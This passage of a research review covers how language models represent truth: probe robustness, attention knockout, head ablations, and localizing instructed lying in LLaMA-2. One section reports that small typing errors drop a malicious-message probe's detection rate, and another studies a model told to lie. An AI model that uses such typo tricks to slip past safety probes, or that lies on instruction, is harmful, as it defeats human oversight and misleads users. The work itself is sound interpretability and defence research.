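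The effect would persist in a comparison with random heads, under mean ablation and on held-out TruthfulQA questions, because the cue is present throughout the benchmark. Testing pairs where only the false answer opens with a negation would expose the problem, because ablating the head would raise the score on those pairs from 0% to 50%.

Namjoo and colleagues produced a cleaner test by removing the pairs that contributed most to the cues. On the remaining 476 pairs, their six-feature classifier scored 52.2%. Training classifiers on these pairs significantly raised their accuracy on new pairs with the cues reversed for five of the nine models whose representations they used. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. Repeating an ablation on the 476 pairs would be an easy check. However, the cleaning may have discarded some good questions, because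 "No" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

### Truth probes on disturbed text

Disturbing the text can also make a real signal harder to find. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable inside a model as they become less like its training text. They worked with ten models and altered statements in five ways:

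- one to five random character edits;
- stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters;
- the inverted word order of the film character Yoda;
- translation into French or Spanish;
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, a model whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that versions with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences of words (correlation −0.69).

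For each altered version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe on the residual stream at the last token. They also prompted the model to classify each statement as correct or incorrect and recorded the probability of its answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 96% and got worse as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for the model's answers.

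Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and another of their slopes is −5.30. The slopes are therefore better for comparing methods than for calculating how much an edit lowers AUROC. With the neural-network probe, they ranged from −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B to −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on the same statements. A flat slope can also mean that a probe was poor before any edits, so its AUROC had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

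Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the results. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the probes' AUROC more than expected from its perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' performance, but the model's own judgement got worse.

### When only the readout fails

A probe can also fail on text that the model handles well. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied how ordinary typing errors affect probes that classify user messages as malicious or benign, rather than statements as true or false. The malicious messages included scams, requests for harmful help and attempts to override the model's instructions.

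In three models, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average but left its length about the same. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts to Llama-3.1-8B were about 35° apart. The effect of a typo fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the end of a message is most vulnerable to typos near the end.

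David and colleagues then made an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as typos, a misplaced capital or a period in place of a question mark. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign messages, the share of malicious messages that the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Llama itself often handled such errors correctly. For example, when asked for the capital of "Crance", it suggested that the user meant France and answered Paris.

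Retraining the probe on messages with typing errors raised the detection rate to 93.8%. David and colleagues reached a higher rate, 98.7%, by adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after each message and training a probe to read at the end of that text. The information was still present despite the typing errors, but the original probe was reading it at a poor position.

The signal for truth may be less robust to small changes in the text than the signal for malicious intent, which often shows in many parts of a message. For example, changing one letter turns Columbia, the capital of South Carolina, into Colombia, the country.

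### When wording changes the task

Rewording a question can also change what the model tries to answer. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The prompts used 500 true and 500 false claims with 18 expressions of belief or doubt. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points less accurate on true claims than on false ones.

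The models often checked the claim when they should have reported the user's belief. Across four expressions of positive belief, an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. Because the correct answer is always yes, the instruction not to fact-check may have worked partly by making the models more agreeable. Still, the errors probably arose because the models used a truth signal where the question didn't call for one, not because they lacked information about the claims. If so, ablating the heads that carry this signal could improve accuracy.

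In a related intervention, Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the attention scores between the answer and the claim at every layer, so that less information about the claim reached the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. When they asked whether the same claims were true, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply become more inclined to say yes. None of the other nine models improved significantly.

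### Fragile knowledge or a fragile readout

When a probe fails on reworded text, the model may have failed to retrieve the fact, or it may have retrieved it in a form or place that the probe can't read. The stored signal is intact in both cases, because editing a prompt doesn't change the weights. "Fragile knowledge" can therefore only mean that the model's access to a fact depends on the wording. Retraining the probe on the new wording and checking the model's own answers help to tell the two apart:

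| Original probe | Retrained probe | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Stay correct | Only the readout depended on the wording |
| Fails | Fails | Stay correct | The signal is at another position or layer, or in a form the probe can't read |
| Fails | Works | Get worse | The signal is readable, but the model doesn't use it properly |
| Fails | Fails | Get worse | The model can't retrieve the fact, or the edit changed the meaning |

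*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers to TruthfulQA. The direction's AUROC fell from above 99.9% on the original wording to between 52% and 59% on paraphrased questions. This shows that the direction depended on the wording, but a probe retrained on the paraphrases might have found the signal in another direction.

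A probe that succeeds after retraining may still be detecting style. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 18% to 47% on HaluEval, and that retraining on HaluEval raised it to 99%. They conclude that the signal was present but pointed in a different direction. However, Namjoo and colleagues reached 97.3% on HaluEval's question-answering set with their six style features. The invented answers in that set average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a probe could do almost as well by detecting length.

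Haller and colleagues provide stronger evidence that access to facts is fragile, because their retrained probes and the model's own judgement both got worse. But their probes read only the last token, and they chose the layer using unaltered text. Some of their random character edits may also have changed the meaning. Their results make it likely that heavily altered text impairs a model's use of facts. When text contains only a few ordinary typos, the experiment by David and colleagues suggests trying a later readout before concluding that the information is gone.

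Paraphrases test access better than random characters do, provided someone checks that the meaning is unchanged. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) directly measures the effect on answers by comparing a model's accuracy on each original question with its accuracy on a paraphrase. Cho and colleagues wrote five variants of each TruthfulQA answer, and their probe reached 92.6% on variants it had not seen. This is evidence against the probe depending on exact wording, but a paraphrase of "No, it doesn't" will usually still contain a negation, which the probe could be detecting.

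Testing a model on the answers without their questions can reveal the remaining cues, provided the answers aren't complete claims. The cleanest design offers the same two answers for two questions, with a different one correct each time. For example, a model can be asked to choose between "Columbia" and "Charleston" as the capital of South Carolina, where Columbia is correct, and then of West Virginia, where Charleston is. A model that sees only the answers must choose the same city both times, so it can't score above 50%. If ablating a head lowers accuracy on such questions, the head can't have been helping merely by detecting the style of the correct answer.

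## Which token positions carry the signal

To complete "The capital of South Carolina is", a model has to combine a subject (South Carolina) with a relation (capital of). These appear at different token positions, and the model produces its answer at the last position. Researchers can therefore test which positions the model needs and at which position an observer can first tell whether an answer is true.

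### Blocking the route between two positions

Ablating a head removes everything that the head moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced a narrower intervention, attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It stops one position from reading another and leaves the rest of the layer working. To keep position r from reading an earlier position c, the researcher changes one entry of the attention mask in every head of a layer:

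M_rc = −∞, so that A_rc = 0 after the softmax

The softmax then spreads the lost weight over the remaining positions. If we block "Carolina" for the earlier head that gave it a weight of 0.6, the weight on "capital" rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The head now moves more information from "capital", which may account for some of the measured effect.

Information can also travel indirectly, through earlier layers or other positions. To reduce this, Geva and colleagues blocked 9 neighbouring layers at once in a GPT-2 model (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 5 in GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters).

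### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they kept the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

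Part of the drop in probability occurs because these models lose probability whenever the last position can't attend to the first one, whatever token is there. When the first position was left open, blocking the subject reduced the probability by at most 40% instead of 60%.

Within the subject, the last token matters most. When Geva and colleagues let the prompt's final position attend to only that subject token, the model usually made the same prediction. When they left a different subject token available instead, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%. In "South Carolina", the last token is "Carolina", the first position from which the model can read the whole name.

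From these and further experiments, they derived a three-step account of recall:

1. Early layers, mainly their MLPs, enrich the last subject token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

The evidence for enrichment comes from using the model's final matrix to convert the residual stream at the last subject token into scores for words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, on average, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Zero ablation may exaggerate both reductions.

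To study extraction, Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at the last position in the same way. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's answer. Blocking the subject cut this to 30.2%, and blocking the other words cut it to 31.5%. At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads weren't simply copying the most prominent word. MLP layers at the last position also had the answer as their top word in 31.3% of prompts, so attention is the main route but not the only one.

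Later work supports the importance of the subject's position more strongly than it supports fixed roles for layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's activations partway through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model could still answer "German" if every layer after the ninth received the ninth layer's version of "Angela Merkel". For most facts, the subject needed no more processing after the early or middle layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They found that early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen-based models, while early MLPs contributed more in GPT and LLaMA models, as in the original account.

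The account also fits some correct answers better than others. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of the 1,209 GPT-2 prompts in the standard collection that Geva and colleagues drew on. They separated the cases and applied causal tracing, which restores parts of a corrupted run. Middle MLP layers at the subject were important for facts the model had probably memorized, while late MLP layers at the last position were critical for guesses and shortcuts. A 60% drop averaged over all these prompts therefore mixes different processes.

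### Wrong answers take the same route

Geva and colleagues used only prompts with correct completions, so their results can't show whether the route from subject to answer carries truth or just associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, or it may invent a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

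To separate such errors, they blocked attention from the subject to the last position and measured how much the distribution over next words changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not.

Associated errors depend on attention to the subject by definition, so finding that dependence again would prove nothing. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report interventions that they didn't use to sort the errors. Corrupting the activations at the subject or at the last position affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, and affected other errors less.

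Probes also had trouble telling associated errors from correct answers:

| Llama-3-8B, AUROC (%) | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last subject token | 65 | 91 |
| Probe at the last position | 69 | 93 |
| Probability of the answer | 49 | 86 |

The subject's position thus carries a signal that the model uses, but that signal may be true or false. A probe there seems to detect mostly whether the model has a strong association with the subject. Strong associations often accompany correct answers, but they can also lead to wrong ones, as when a model associates Obama with Chicago. The scores of 65% and 69% don't rule out that the position also carries some information about truth.

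### The end of a statement

A recall prompt stops before the answer, whereas a complete statement includes it, so the model can compare all the statement's parts only once it reaches the final word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find where the result of that comparison appears. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", making the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

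Three groups of activations moved the verdict:

| Position | What the activations probably hold |
|---|---|
| The city's name | Which city it is |
| "Canada" and the period after it | Information about the whole statement |
| The end of the prompt | The verdict the model is about to give |

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations at "Canada" and the period represent whether the statement is true. The patch alone can't establish this, because the patched activations may encode only the city's identity, with the comparison happening in later layers.

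Their steering experiment is better evidence. They computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, using statements about cities and their negations. Then they added it at the end of false statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", or subtracted it from true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally judged true ones, or the reverse. Making false statements look true scored 0.85, and making true ones look false scored 0.97. A direction learned from cities can't supply the meaning of a Spanish word, so the model must be responding to something more general.

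Part of what the truth direction picks up may be plausibility. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction without truth labels, using text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95). The truth direction works better, but given this comparison, truth accounts for less of its effect than the raw scores suggest.

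The method used to find the direction also mattered. A logistic regression trained on the same city statements classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but steering with its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

In the patching experiments, the 7B and 13B models summarized statements at the end, but the 70B model did this for cities and not for Spanish words. Steering the 70B model at the end of Spanish statements still scored 0.81 and 0.95, so a model can evidently respond to a signal inserted at a position where patching finds no summary.

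Even when a token position holds a summary, that is not evidence of where the model stores the fact. Copying the activation transfers the result of an earlier computation, as in the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. The layers that retrieve Toronto's location could do so at the city's name, several tokens earlier.

Punctuation can also carry a summary of sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing the direction for positive or negative sentiment from a model's activations at every token lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 38%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18%. Commas therefore account for nearly half of the drop in accuracy, but only about a quarter of the drop in logit difference, which fell by 71% with removal at every token and 18% with removal only at commas.

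Models differ widely in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then zeroed the activations at periods and question marks, or at all other tokens, one layer at a time. The punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma. Zeroing a whole position is a drastic change, and results on sentiment and rules may not carry over to facts about the world. Still, the GPT-2 results make it more plausible that a head attending to a period, like the "structural" voters in NoVo, collects content there.

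### The words that make an answer right

In a longer reply, the last token may be far from the claim that matters. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. They used a language model to identify these tokens.

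They let four models answer freely on ten datasets and trained probes at different positions to predict whether the answer was correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC in percent was:

| Position of the probe | Trivia | Pronouns (WinoBias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 76 | 82 | 72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 85 | 92 | 92 |
| Last token of the whole reply | 71 | 82 | 74 |

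The signal was already strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly at the end. The peak isn't always much higher than the signal elsewhere. On trivia, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 83% at the exact answer and 81% at the end of the reply.

These scores measure only how well a probe can read the signal. Orgad and colleagues didn't intervene at the exact answer to test whether the model uses it. A probe trained on one task worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts, so the probes didn't detect one general property of correctness.

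Part of the signal at the start of an answer may be ordinary uncertainty. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured only how widely three models spread their probability when choosing the first meaningful token of an answer. On two sets of factual questions, this spread predicted errors at least as well as generating ten more answers and checking whether they agreed. They note that the measure has limits when a model is confident and wrong. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors are of this kind, and the answer's probability did no better than guessing on them.

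Later tokens still add some signal when the answer involves reasoning. *DRIFT* (2026) trained an error detector on Qwen2.5-7B's complete answers to a test of professional and academic knowledge, then tested it on partial answers. Its AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5% of the tokens.

### Does the signal come from the question or the answer?

A probe reading the token "Columbia" can use information that attention has carried over from the question, or information from the answer itself. Luo, Peng and colleagues argue in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) that some answers depend on the first source and some on the second. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, on four sets of factual questions.

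In one example from Luo and colleagues, the question is "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and the reply is "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education...". The exact question tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". For a probe at layer k, they blocked attention from all later positions to these tokens in layers 1 through k. Blocking only a few of these layers would let information from the tokens reach later positions through the others. They kept the reply fixed and measured whether the probe still classified it the same way. Because the reply was fixed, the experiment tests where the probe's signal comes from, not what the model uses to answer.

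If the verdict flipped, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. They then found that the probe's output changed a lot in one group and hardly at all in the other. This is largely built into the definition, although a verdict can flip after a small change near the threshold, and a large change can fall short of it. The case for two pathways has to rest on other tests:

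- *Changed questions.* They took replies that were correct and replaced the subject of the question with one from another question. With "Georgia" in place of "South Carolina", for example, "Columbia" becomes wrong. The probe's verdict flipped significantly more often in the question-anchored group.
- *Missing questions.* They ran the model on the reply alone. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored cases and stayed about the same for the others.
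- *Knowledge.* Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects.
- *Prediction.* From the undisturbed activations, another probe could tell which group a case belonged to, with an AUROC of 75% to 93% in the three models they report in most detail.

These tests use new interventions or measurements, but they all rely on the original grouping, and a simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose a probe calls every answer wrong when the key words of the question are removed. Its verdict can then change only for answers it first called correct. Suppose also that it first calls 50 of 100 answers correct and 50 wrong, and is right about 40 in each set. The 50 it called correct would form the question-anchored group, which would be 80% correct, and the other 50 would form the answer-anchored group, which would be 20% correct.

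The same explanation would also account for the other findings. Replacing the subject makes a correct reply wrong, so the probe's classification should change only if it initially classified the reply as correct. Removing the question would again leave the "wrong" classifications unchanged. A second probe could predict the group just by reproducing the first probe's classification. To rule this out, researchers could compare the groups using only answers that the first probe initially classified as correct.

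The probe's position is another reason for doubt. Luo and colleagues found the same split when they read the activations just before the exact answer, at "is" in "It is Columbia". A verdict that survives the knockout there can't come from "Columbia", because the model hasn't processed that word yet. It could come from earlier words of the reply, the rest of the question or a default verdict.

Even where the probe reads "Columbia", without the question it can't determine whether the answer is right, because "It is Columbia" could answer many questions. It could only detect a feature that tends to accompany correct answers, such as how common the name is. This reply goes on to mention the South Carolina State House, so a probe at the end could detect whether the parts of the reply agree or contradict each other.

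The grouping has some practical value. On real search queries, training a separate probe for each group raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 70.2% to 74.6%, while combining two ordinary probes raised it to 71.2%. But training separate probes for answers first judged correct and answers first judged wrong might also help.

### A fair comparison for a blocked position

Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence that a question's key words matter comes from their controls. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens instead changed the probe's output much less, and by a similar amount in both groups. Replacing random tokens instead of the subject flipped fewer verdicts in each group, so general disruption doesn't explain the results. The second control also suggests that the groups differ in degree, since replacing the subject affected even answer-anchored cases more than replacing random tokens did.

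Random tokens are a weak control, however. Apart from "capital" and "South Carolina", the question about Columbia contains only "What", "is", "the", "of" and a question mark. A knockout that does more damage than blocking these tokens shows only that content words matter more than function words. A stricter control would use a longer question, such as "What is the capital of South Carolina, a state with long beaches?", and block "long beaches". The control should have as many tokens as the subject and be about as far from the answer. It should include the first position of the text only if the main knockout does, because blocking that position did so much damage in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

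Even a large drop in the truth probe's accuracy wouldn't show that the blocked position carried a truth signal. To check, the researcher could train a second probe on something else that depends on the subject, such as whether the question concerns a coastal state. If the same knockout sharply lowers the accuracy of both probes, the truth probe may have needed only the state's name from that position.

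## Attention heads whose removal changes the answer

Attention knockout stops every head in a layer from reading a position, so it can't show which heads the model relies on. Other researchers leave all positions open and switch off, weaken or strengthen a few chosen heads. They often study cases where a model has the right information but answers wrongly because the prompt contains a falsehood or tells it to lie. Changing a handful of heads can restore many of the correct answers. Most of the evidence suggests that these heads move, copy or suppress words from the prompt rather than hold false information themselves.

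### Copying wrong labels from examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how a model answers a question when the solved examples before it in the prompt are wrong. They gave GPT-J 40 examples at a time from 14 text classification datasets, such as news articles to sort by topic. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, so every sports article might be labelled "Business". Average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones.

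The two kinds of prompt lead to similar predictions in the first half of the network. Halawi and colleagues read off a prediction after each layer with the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues also used to convert the residual stream into word scores. On most datasets, accuracy on the two kinds of prompt diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28. Zeroing all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLP layers after layer 16 raised it only to 38.0%.

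To find the heads responsible, they computed a score from attention alone:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to all other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

The experiment used toy prompts that ask the model to sort objects into vegetables, sports and animals. Suppose every vegetable in the prompt is labeled "sport" and the new object is a beet. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables and 0.2 on the labels of earlier sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores zero.

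Halawi and colleagues zeroed the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels shrank by 38.9% on average, or roughly 11 of the 28 points. About one of those points came from lower accuracy with correct labels. Zeroing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it.

When only half the labels were wrong, removing the selected heads closed less of the gap, 15%. These percentages are unstable where the gap is small. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, with random labels, removing the selected heads closed 116% of the gap and removing random heads closed 47%.

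Halawi and colleagues call the five heads false induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next. On the toy prompts, the five heads raised the logit of the swapped label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label. The average difference for 100 random sets of five heads was −0.04.

However, the selection score does not depend on whether the labels are true. With correct labels, the same heads would presumably copy the label "vegetable" that follows earlier vegetables. Removing them lowers accuracy only slightly in that case, probably because GPT-J can classify many inputs without copying. About 60% of the gap remained after the ablation. Halawi and colleagues say that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing the heads may itself have lowered accuracy.

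### Carrying a false premise into the answer

A single wrong detail in a question can also mislead a model. If a user asks why Albert Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, the model may answer without correcting the date, even though it correctly gives 1921 when asked directly. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, wrote such questions about prizes and films, using only facts the model could recall. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the true detail.

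They searched for the heads responsible in three runs, after adding a fill-in-the-blank sentence about the fact to each question:

1. Run the question normally and record every head's output.
2. Replace the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original question with one head's output taken from the masked run and all other heads fixed at their original outputs. Measure how much the score of the true detail changes.

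A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had much larger effects than the rest. Yuan and colleagues zeroed these heads only at the tokens of the false detail.

| Llama 2 chat model and questions | Heads zeroed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 5 | 46.5 | 77.7 |
| 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4 | 38.6 |
| 13B, films | 15 | 24.3 | 59.0 |
| 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8 | 24.3 |

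With random heads, accuracy on the film questions stayed at 46.2% for the smaller model and 23.9% for the larger one. In the smaller model, heads chosen on prize questions worked almost as well on films, with accuracy between 76.6% and 77.4%. In the larger model, accuracy ranged from 38.2% to 63.0%, depending on which question template the researchers used to choose the heads.

Yuan and colleagues plot the attention of two heads, both of which attend mainly to nearby tokens. They argue that such heads cause errors because they don't capture the connection between the false detail and the subject. A simpler explanation is that the heads help the model process the detail itself. A name or date often spans several tokens, and an early head that attends to neighbouring tokens may help join them. Without that head, the model may fail to represent "1920" and instead output the date it learned in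 training.

Masking the detail in the question would test this. If replacing "1920" with "XX" also raised accuracy on the film questions to about 78%, the heads would probably only be passing on the detail. Ablating them should then also make the model worse at using a true detail that it could learn only from the prompt.

### Memory against the prompt

Some heads seem to affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied them with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple", from memory, or "Google", from the prompt. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

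Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position. Several heads strongly promoted the false answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10 (layer and head, both counted from zero), accounted for about 70% of the total effect in the opposite direction. Even these two attended mainly to "Google". They favoured the fact mostly by lowering the logit of "Google", and did little to raise that of "Apple".

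Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the heads' attention from the last position to the false answer by five. The heads suppress what they attend to, so this raised the share of factual answers to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

L10H0, one of the heads that promote the false answer, also helps GPT-2 small name a country's capital. It moves the country's name to the last position, according to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The same head can therefore bring forward either a word the model needs for a correct answer or a false answer from the prompt.

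Two groups repeated the experiment in 2025 and confirmed the main pattern in both models, but found that it depended heavily on the prompts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that even without the false statement, the correct fact was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original sentences. They built a cleaner set and turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". The counts below are for GPT-2 small, before and after strengthening the two suppressing heads.

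| Prompt | Heads | Factual answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Rewording the prompt, with no change to the model, raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as strengthening the heads did. With the question format, strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 factual ones. For most of the prompts where the false answer disappeared, the model gave another wrong or irrelevant word, as we would expect if the heads suppress the false answer but don't supply the factual one.

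Dotsinski and colleagues found much weaker specialization in Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head strongly promoted the false answer. Switching it off raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%, and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact had a similarly small effect. Influence over the answer may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

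The subject of the prompt also matters. Many of the original prompts ask who makes a product whose name includes the company, such as the "Honda Aviator". In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the subject contained the correct answer in 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small. When they multiplied the two heads' attention by ten, the model gave the factual answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. About five in six of the factual answers therefore came from prompts that already contained the answer, so the model may have recalled few of them from its weights.

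Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or anything the model might copy. They replaced the false statement with a true one, giving the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm, but the share of correct answers fell below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten times, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". In the original task, strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small by up to ten times left the false answer dominant, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

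Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide a head's influence. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the factual one when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

### Following an instruction to lie

In the experiments so far, the prompt supplied the false answer. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instead told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to give wrong answers to easy true-or-false questions. On scientific facts, its accuracy was 96.2% when told to be honest and 4.4% when told to lie. A model with no information about the answers would score about 50% either way, so the model must be using information about truth to choose the wrong answer so reliably.

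Campbell and colleagues instructed the model to answer honestly in one run and to lie in another, then copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions. Copying the outputs of all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Using 50 statements, they then left one head at a time out of the copying and found that only 46 of the 320 lowered accuracy when omitted. Copying just those 46 heads' outputs raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83.0%, compared with 64% for all 320. Copying the 46 heads' outputs from the lying run into the honest run lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

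Patching the same heads also affected accuracy on other topics and with other instructions, but to very different degrees. With the original lying instruction, patching raised accuracy on inventions to only 40.2%. With a shorter instruction and a different opening for the reply, patching raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2.5% to 98.1%.

The effect depended strongly on how many positions the researchers patched:

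| Final positions patched | Accuracy on scientific facts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 35.2 |
| 15 | 70.4 |
| 20 | 81.1 |
| 25 | 83.0 |
| 30 | 83.0 |

In this test, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", which takes up roughly the last dozen tokens. The jump between 10 and 15 positions therefore probably comes from around the end of the user's message, where Marks and Tegmark also found a summary of the statement. Patching the last position alone did very little, so these heads don't simply put a finished answer there.

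In the early and middle layers, some probes trained at the last position under one instruction, to answer honestly or to lie, still worked under the other, with accuracies of up to about 90%. After about layer 23, many fell far below chance, some to 10%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses this estimate. The later probes may also be detecting which word the model is about to output. The model outputs "True" for true statements when honest and for false ones when lying, so a probe for the word would also fall below chance when tested under the other instruction. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, intent or the answer itself.

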